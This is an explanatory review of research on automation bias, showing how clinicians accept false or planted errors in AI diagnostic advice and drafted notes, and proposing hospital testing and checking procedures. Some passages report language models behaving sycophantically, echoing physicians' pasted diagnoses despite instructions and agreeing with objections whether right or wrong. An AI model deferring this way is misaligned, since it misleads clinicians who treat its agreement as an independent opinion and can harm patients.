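The most direct evidence on language models is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six vignettes. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

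The physicians had 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes per case. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual sources, but didn't have to. Half of the 44 physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received deliberate errors in three of the six. The cases came in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

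The trial's main score covered each physician's three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, according to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and 9 if it was a reasonable alternative. Each of the other items earned at most one point, so the score depends heavily on that one answer. In an earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the most likely diagnosis was worth only two points.

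| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in the main score was 14.0 points. For the top diagnosis, the preprint gives an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Both effects are large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

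The averages understate how much wrong advice lowered scores, because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If physicians in that group matched the comparison group's 84.9% on those three cases, they must have scored about 62% on the other three to average 73.3%. The adjusted difference on the flawed cases would then be about 28 points, twice the published average. This estimate is rough because the errors may have made physicians suspicious of the sound advice too. In that case, they would have lost points on the sound cases as well, and the effect on the flawed cases would be smaller.

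The same calculation for the top diagnosis also gives about 62%, so the physicians still got most of the flawed cases right. The published standard deviation of scores was much higher in the flawed group (30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if some physicians noticed an error and others followed it.

NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed recommendations had no effect on those who did not consult it, the adjusted loss among those who did was about 40 points per flawed case (28 divided by 0.7). In a hospital where staff read every draft, the loss would be closer to 40 points than to 14.

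The researchers planned the errors rather than using mistakes that GPT-4o happened to make. They wanted subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. *Trust or Verify?* describes the flawed information as "generated by the LLM", so the model may have written the wording on request. Either way, the trial can't show how often physicians would miss the model's own errors. Those might be harder to catch, because nobody has made sure that a doctor could identify them, or easier, if they contradict other parts of the answer.

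The physicians who received errors did worse than those who received sound advice, despite 20 hours of training. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how either group would have done with only their usual sources. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

GPT-4o is now an old model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warning signals, used ChatGPT-5.1, but it gave both groups planted errors, so it doesn't measure how much the errors lowered scores. A newer model may make fewer errors, but that alone would not make physicians better at spotting the remaining ones.

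### Whether the source of the advice matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have criticised the Pakistani trial, arguing that wrong information misleads reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads a false statement in a colleague's referral letter may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. All the wrong recommendations in the trial came from ChatGPT, so the lower scores could reflect either trust in a machine or the effect of false information from any source.

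Giving physicians the same wrong advice under different labels would settle whether they accept it because of its source or its content. One randomly chosen group would believe that a language model wrote the advice, another would believe that an experienced colleague did, and a third would receive no advice. If physicians follow the advice more often when they think it came from a machine, the difference is automation bias in the strict sense. If both labelled groups do equally badly, the content is to blame.

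Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran most of this experiment before ChatGPT existed, in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading chest X-rays. Each participant saw eight cases with an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as the output of an AI system in half of the study and as the opinion of an experienced radiologist in the other half.

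The label did not significantly affect how often either group reached the right diagnosis, but the accuracy of the advice did. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38 points more often. This supports the criticism, because physicians in this experiment followed wrong advice at similar rates whether they thought it came from a machine or a person.

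The radiologists' results are compatible with the label having no effect or doubling the odds of a correct diagnosis (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.86 to 2.2). The advice was a suggested diagnosis in an online exercise, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that gives several paragraphs of fluent reasoning and answers follow-up questions. Because every participant received advice, the experiment can't show how they would have done without it.

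Telling staff to distrust AI will achieve little if they follow wrong advice from any source. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly change their diagnoses. A hospital whose doctors say they are sceptical of AI should not assume that they will reject AI's errors.

The quality ratings also help to distinguish noticing bad advice from accepting it. Inaccurate advice lowered the radiologists' ratings two and a half times as much as the other physicians', so the radiologists were better at noticing that something was wrong, but many still gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants also felt less confident about diagnoses that turned out to be wrong, which suggests that some had doubts and did not act on them.

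Among the radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times, and 44% were right once. Among the physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 17% were right both times, 42% were wrong both times, and 41% were right once. Gaube and colleagues describe those who were wrong both times as susceptible to bad advice, but two cases per person are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, 25% would resist both, 25% would resist neither and 50% would resist one, which is close to the observed split. If a manager used a short test like this to identify doctors who can't be trusted with AI, the results would mostly reflect chance.

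### Earlier experiments with imaging software

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested clinicians with and without AI, though it used an imaging model rather than a language model. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways, had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see the model's predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician judged two vignettes without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased.

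AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did worse with the biased model than on their own, a harm that the Pakistani trial could not isolate. The explanations should have exposed the bias, because they showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But they helped clinicians using the biased model only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the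 participants had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased in this way, so a better-informed group might have made more use of the explanations.

With these figures, the formula above shows that the software without explanations raises average accuracy only if it behaves like the biased model in fewer than about one case in five (2.9 divided by 14.2). This threshold applies to one imaging task and shouldn't be applied to chatbots. But it shows that a little bad advice can cancel the benefit of much more good advice when the bad advice lowers accuracy far more than the good advice raises it.

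*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a more extreme result in mammography. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

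| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups rated almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct output would have seen no reason to worry about the juniors. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the ratings wrong.

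These numbers are probably higher than they would be in ordinary practice. The system was simulated, and the researchers had built up its credibility before the errors began. They also compared incorrect suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of each fall may come from losing useful help.

Experience seems to protect clinicians only in part. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast cancer assessment, found that training level had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). However, it tested only 20 residents, who read descriptions of findings instead of images, and the paper calls for larger studies to confirm the result. In the chest X-ray experiment, no personal characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted which physicians within either group would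 follow wrong advice. Exempting senior staff from testing would therefore be unwise.

### When advice improves decisions

A tendency to follow advice helps when the advice is good. NEJM Clinician reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 did significantly better in a trial in which 92 physicians, 67 of them fully qualified attending physicians and 25 residents, managed five complex cases based on real patients. Some had only conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the others also had GPT-4. Unlike the Pakistani trial, this one included a group without AI help. No errors were planted in GPT-4's advice, so the trial shows the overall benefit of that advice but not what happens when it is wrong.

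*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the "probability" of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were on their own. The tenfold figure almost certainly refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise the accuracy of someone who is right half the time to about 91%.

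In an editorial on the Michigan experiment, a team led by Rohan Khera of Yale University made the same point about imaging models. They wrote that deferring to a model may benefit patients where it performs well and harm them where it performs badly. The overall accuracy of a clinician using AI is therefore a poor measure of whether that clinician catches errors, because a doctor who agreed with everything would score highly on a sample of mostly correct output.

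A test should therefore report accuracy separately for sound and flawed advice, and count how often clinicians reject true statements. A doctor who crosses out every statement about drug interactions will catch the false one about clarithromycin but also delete warnings that the patient needs.

### Patient messages and visit notes

Checking a drafted message differs from diagnosing a vignette because the physician only has to decide whether to send the draft, not produce an answer. A physician who leaves the draft unchanged accepts any error in it.

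*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language models that draft replies to patients' messages. In pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. This suggests that few drafts were sent unedited, which is mildly reassuring, but an edit doesn't show that the clinician checked the facts. The drafts tended to be longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves, so the edits could easily have been cuts for length.

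Some of these studies measured editing by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Correcting "methotrexate daily" to "methotrexate weekly" takes only four changes, while deleting a polite closing sentence takes dozens and leaves the dangerous dose in place. A hospital that monitors edit distance can therefore tell how much its staff rewrite, but it learns almost nothing about whether they catch errors.

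Larger collections of messages don't remove this problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones, which can show where drafts fall short of what a doctor would write, and so how much work they leave. Testing whether doctors catch false statements requires giving them drafts that are known to contain some.

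There is some direct evidence that review removes errors from visit notes. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often wrong words that make no sense in context, like the Dutch scribe's "plant care". A language model's false sentences usually fit the rest of the note, so reviewers may catch fewer of them.

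Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. If a discharge letter leaves out a patient's warfarin, the rest of the medicines list still looks correct, and the doctor won't spot the omission unless she remembers the patient or checks the medication chart. A test that plants only false statements will therefore overestimate how well staff protect patients.

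Review also takes time. *For the record* cites one set of simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. If the clinic allows only 30 minutes, the catch rate measured in an unhurried simulation won't apply there.

### A test with a hospital's own drafts

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians catch false output by giving them drafts with known errors. It should use copies of real drafts in a test system, so that no planted error can reach a patient's record. The best errors to plant are those that reviewers found when they counted the model's false statements and omissions, because using the model's own errors avoids the main artificiality of the Pakistani trial.

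The proportion of flawed drafts should be low, because a clinician who keeps finding errors will look harder than one who has seen 50 sound letters in a row. In that trial, half of the cases in one group were flawed, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the later suggestions were. One flawed draft in ten is still a higher rate of serious errors than many services would see, but it keeps the test to a manageable length.

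The hospital should prepare two versions of each draft, one accurate and one with an error, and randomly assign which one each clinician reads. It can then compare how clinicians handle the same letter with and without the error. Another group should write the letters without AI, since unaided letters contain errors too. Participants need the same time and access to the patient's records as they have at work.

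The test should record separately whether the clinician noticed the false sentence, left it in the signed version, and acted on it. A comment or query on the sentence shows that the clinician noticed it. A simulated order, such as a repeat prescription for warfarin with no blood test, shows whether the clinician acted on it. Problems at different stages call for different responses. If staff notice errors but leave them in, more training in spotting them is unlikely to help.

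Suppose 20 clinicians each review 30 drafts, three of which contain one planted error each, and together they correct 45 of the 60 errors. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%, or somewhat wider because each clinician reviewed several of the errors. The sample is large enough to show that clinicians miss a substantial share of errors, but not to rank the 20 clinicians.

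The catch rate $c$ can be combined with $h$, the share of drafts that contain a serious error. If no draft has more than one, the share of signed documents that still contain a serious error is

$$r = h(1-c).$$

Of the University of California notes that Taylor and colleagues studied, 2.5% contained a hallucination in one of the two most severe grades. If clinicians caught 75% of these errors, about 0.6% of signed notes would still contain one. That estimate is probably too low, because the 2.5% includes only errors that physicians noticed in their own notes. The hospital needs independent reviewers to estimate $h$.

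## What makes false output easy to accept, and which checks help

If clinicians correct 75% of the serious errors in a set of drafts, 25% remain. Some may remain because the text is long, fluent or full of reasons, and others because of the situation, such as when a doctor reads the machine's answer before forming her own. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. Many of the best-controlled experiments tested members of the public, so not all of their results apply to clinicians.

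### Length and expressed doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. The readers estimated the probability that each answer was right from the text alone, while the researchers also had the models' token probabilities.

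The readers' estimates were much further from the models' real accuracy than the token probabilities. Mark Steyvers calls this difference the "calibration gap" in UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly trusted the answers too much. However, the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Anyone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time will look overconfident on such a set.

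The choice of questions less easily explains why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' token probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 at this task, and the readers scored about 0.6. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers might be wrong, but readers received little of it.

In another experiment, the team varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version was a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The longer the explanation, the more readers trusted it. But longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence. Longer explanations also contain more reasons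 and detail, so the experiment can't show whether the length, the reasons or the detail raised trust.

The doubt a model expressed strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, readers' confidence was more accurate and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

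The participants' own answers did not improve, though. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little without a way to find a better one. A pharmacist who reads "I am not sure whether clarithromycin affects warfarin" can open a drug reference, so honest wording should help her more than it helped these participants, though the study didn't test clinicians.

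### Trust in inaccurate medical advice

Lay people also trust wrong medical answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), the preprint of a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025, asked participants to rate doctors' and AI-generated answers to medical questions. The participants could not tell which were which, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers were rated slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people prefer them.

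A clinician can compare an answer with her own knowledge, which most of those participants could not do, but this advantage shrinks outside her specialty. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, some trainees named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a model. The trainees also mentioned the breadth of general practice and the lack of a colleague to ask. Interviews can't measure influence the trainees didn't notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias among clinicians, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

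### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to help users judge whether to trust a prediction. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

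Each lay participant judged whether 12 photographs of moles showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless nevus. An image model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Participants saw its predictions in one of four forms: with only a confidence figure, with a heat map of the regions that mattered, with similar images, or with a written explanation. GPT-4V, an older language model that accepts images, wrote the explanations, so when the image model was wrong, GPT-4V gave reasons for the wrong answer.

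| Form of the advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With an explanation in words | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations in words made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On average they still helped most, because the AI was right on ten of the twelve cases. By these figures, they would give higher average accuracy than the bare prediction until the AI was wrong on about 42% of cases, at which point neither form would be worth using. The objection to them is that they lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes, and a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

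The explanations tended to apply vague criteria to ambiguous features and rarely described signs that were not there. For one unusual but benign mole, the image model predicted melanoma and GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Lay people found the written explanations persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them poor. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which is evidence against the idea that precise detail persuades. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the text sound confident, so tone may partly explain the effect.

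The physicians had the harder task of looking at a photograph of a skin disease and typing as many as three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that expertise protected them.

That interpretation is doubtful. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, because both score zero. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where physicians had more accuracy to lose, bad advice was associated with a large drop. Better evidence for the value of expertise is that 320 medical students depended more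 on the AI than the physicians did on the same task.

The explanation in words raised physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction, though the difference could easily be chance. It also raised the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy to 0.49, from 0.08 when they worked without AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. More confidence helps only if it rises on right answers and not on wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, so a hospital shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

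None of these experiments isolated the effect of citations or exact figures. Readers can check a citation, but it may also reassure those who don't, and the cited paper may not exist.

### A body part that does not exist

Specialists can miss a false but plausible term even in a sentence they have singled out for attention. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, which Google published in May 2024, describes a family of medical models called Med-Gemini. One example showed a model's report on a head scan beside a radiologist's report on the same scan. The model's report included an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of dead tissue in the basilar ganglia, a structure that does not exist. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help to control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem.

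The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it before publication. The paper presented the infarct as something the radiologist had missed. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google, which changed the term in its blog post without saying so. After he complained publicly, Google restored the original output and added a caption describing "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its report in August 2025.

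Google called the error a misspelling copied from the training text. If that is right, finding it in other reports would not show that the phrase is correct. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought a hallucination much more likely than a typo. Either way, a reader who doesn't know where the word came from has to decide whether the infarct is in the basal ganglia or in the territory of the basilar artery.

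The phrase also looks reliable because it specifies a side, an age and a location, and a specialist can read "basal" without noticing the extra letters. According to the next sentence of the model's report, no infarction was visible. A radiologist would probably take this to mean no recent infarction, but it should still have prompted a second look. One case can't show how often experts miss such errors, and some of the 50 authors may never have read that line closely. A hospital can have the same problem if five people sign off a document and each assumes that another has checked it.

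### Who answers first

Xu and colleagues also had half of the participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis first, then reconsidered with its advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and for physicians.

A participant counts as deferential if all of her correct final answers were on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was higher in most conditions when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 percentage points, in the group that read explanations in words.

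This may be because a physician who already has a diagnosis can test the AI's explanation against it, whereas one who has none may build her diagnosis from the explanation. If the explanation mentions an irregular border, she may see an ambiguous border as irregular. Psychologists call this influence of a first suggestion anchoring.

The measurements behind this account are weak, however. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. The definition of "deferential" also includes people who are simply inaccurate. Each physician saw about two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI on those cases and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 69% to 78% chance of getting them all wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. For the same reason, the finding that deferential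 participants were less accurate to begin with is partly a result of the definition.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting a language model before answering with consulting it afterward. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially prompted version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then revised.

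Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after they then used the AI. The same physicians gave both sets of answers, so part of the improvement may have come from a second attempt. Physicians who used the AI first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

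This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to think first, because the researchers planted no errors and the model alone scored 87%. (The abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median.) When the model is better than the physicians, those who follow it more closely will score higher. The trial shows which order gives the better average score with a strong model on such cases, but not which order protects patients when the model is wrong.

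Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors who see the AI's advice before answering gain 12 points when it is sound and lose 25 when it is flawed, while doctors who answer first gain 9 and lose 12. Seeing the advice first gives the higher average as long as fewer than about 19% of the recommendations are flawed. A hospital may still have doctors answer first because this produces fewer serious failures, or because it records what they thought before they saw the advice.

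Even in this trial, physicians who answered first sometimes did worse after seeing the AI's analysis. Their score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

Physicians also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the physician had pasted her answers into the prompt and in 3% when she had not. Her answers evidently affected the model's analysis even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A doctor who types "I think this is a pulmonary embolism, do you agree?" therefore shouldn't treat the model's agreement as a second opinion.

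*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how the two effects could form a loop, in which a clinician's mistake shapes the model's answer and the answer then seems to confirm the mistake. It suggests starting with a neutral prompt and recording both independent judgements before sharing either, but presents these suggestions as hypotheses. Both are easy to follow, since a doctor can write her diagnosis on paper and paste only the case into the prompt.

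### Time pressure and claims that are hard to check

None of the experiments above varied the time available for each case. AHRQ says that over-reliance on automation is a particular risk when people are short of time or have a high workload. Hospitals often buy AI tools to save time, so the staff who most need a tool may also be the least likely to check its output. AHRQ also says that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor whose notes come from an AI scribe may therefore remember less about the patient, which makes checking from memory less reliable.

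Reliable output can also lead people to stop checking it. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, gave The Verge the example of software that turns a doctor's shorthand, "ASA 325 mg qd", into a plain instruction to take aspirin daily. After many correct conversions, he said, doctors stop reading the patient's version. They would then miss it if the software mistook ASA for the anaesthetists' scale with the same abbreviation.

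Clinicians are also more likely to defer when a claim is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Hospitals can make verification easier by linking each statement in a draft to the line in the record that supports it, so that a check takes seconds. A doctor who has to log in to another system and search through scanned letters will probably skip the check.

Junior staff need particular attention. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's. When they changed their rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A hospital can therefore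 ask staff why they changed their minds to find out whether they looked at the evidence again or were merely reassured by the AI.

### Warning signals

A warning could direct attention to the drafts most likely to be wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of planted errors in Pakistan, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. They gave 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult as they wished. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

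One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark to give physicians a rough idea of what to expect. The second gave a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the effect could be small or substantial. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each of them. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination helped. The benchmark figure could even backfire in a hospital, because clinicians who read "90% accurate" may check the output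 less carefully.

The colour can be wrong. Suppose clinicians catch 75% of errors without any signal, 90% of those marked red and only 40% of those marked green, because green reassures them (again, the numbers are invented). If the signal marks 80% of errors red, the overall catch rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 80\% .$$

If the signal marks only 60% of the errors red, the catch rate is 70%, which is worse than with no signal. With these numbers, the signal must mark more than 70% of the errors red to help.

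Three models catch more errors than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time. But models learn from much of the same text, so all three may miss a false claim that is common on the web. Averaging their ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. Ratings of 95, 90 and 25 average 70, which hides how low the third rating is. Using the lowest rating would reveal the disagreement but cause more false alarms.

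False alarms would be a bigger problem on a ward than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were flawed. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 drafts if a signal turned red for 80% of flawed drafts and 10% of sound ones.

| | Half of the drafts flawed | 5% of the drafts flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts marked red | 400 | 40 |
| Sound drafts marked red | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red marks that are right | 89% | 30% |
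| Flawed drafts marked green | 100 | 10 |

If 5% of the drafts were flawed, seven out of ten warnings would be false, and staff might learn to ignore them. A hospital that wants to use such a signal should test it at a realistic error rate and include flawed drafts that the signal marks green. The main danger is an error that comes without a warning, and a trial in which every planted error is flagged would not test for that.

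### A checking procedure

The evidence is stronger for some parts of a checking procedure than for others, and none of these trials tested a complete procedure. The discharge letter for the woman with pneumonia can serve as an example.

Before opening the draft, the doctor spends half a minute listing what the letter must contain: the penicillin allergy, the warfarin, the INR of 4.5, the clarithromycin and the date of the next blood test. Writing the list first keeps the draft from influencing her judgement, and when she compares the two, she sees that the draft leaves out the warfarin. If she doesn't remember the patient well enough to write the list, she should open the record first.

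She then traces each important claim to its source. For facts about the patient, that should be the original entry, such as the medication chart or laboratory result, not an earlier letter. Shah described a note at Providence in which someone had recorded a pathology result as negative when it was positive for cancer. An AI tool repeated the error in its summary, and a doctor who checked the summary only against that note would have missed it.

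A quick comparison with the patient's record is sometimes enough to catch a false statement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model stated that a patient had a fever when her temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. One physician noticed and objected, and the model immediately agreed. That agreement is not further evidence that the physician was right, because a model may also agree when the objection is wrong.

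For general claims like "Clarithromycin does not affect warfarin", the doctor needs a drug reference or a guideline. A citation counts as support only after someone has opened it and found the claim there. If she can't find a source, she should delete the sentence or ask a pharmacist. Asking the model again is a poor substitute because it may repeat the same falsehood, but a changed answer is a good reason to stop. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, told The Verge that MedGemma, another Google model, found the problem on a rib X-ray when her question included the patient's details. When she asked only what the image showed, it described a normal chest.

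Nobody has time to trace every sentence, so the effort should depend on the harm an error could cause.

| Part of the letter | Check before signing |
|---|---|
| Allergies, drugs, doses and intervals | Compare every item with the chart, and look up any claim about an interaction |
| Diagnoses, test results and follow-up | Compare every item with the original entry |
| Account of the hospital stay | Read in full and trace anything surprising |
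| Greetings and general advice | Read once |

The doctor should apply these checks even when a sentence looks obviously right. A warning in the model's prompt may reduce the errors that reach her, but it doesn't replace the checks.

Finally, the hospital keeps a log of errors that passed review. Each entry records the false or missing statement, the model version, the prompt, who found the error and how. Pharmacists, family doctors and patients will find many of these errors, so they need an easy way to report them. If three entries in a month concern warfarin, the hospital can add an automatic check for that drug, which will probably prevent more errors than another reminder to be careful.

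A log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, the hospital can have two people review the same sample independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%, so her 15 errors are probably about 60% of the total. This gives

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25 .$$

Together they found 23 different errors, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other.

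### The errors that remain and the time it takes

Assuming at most one serious error per draft, this many of every 1,000 signed letters would still contain one:

| Drafts with a serious error | Reviewers catch 50% | Catch 75% | Catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 25 | 10 |

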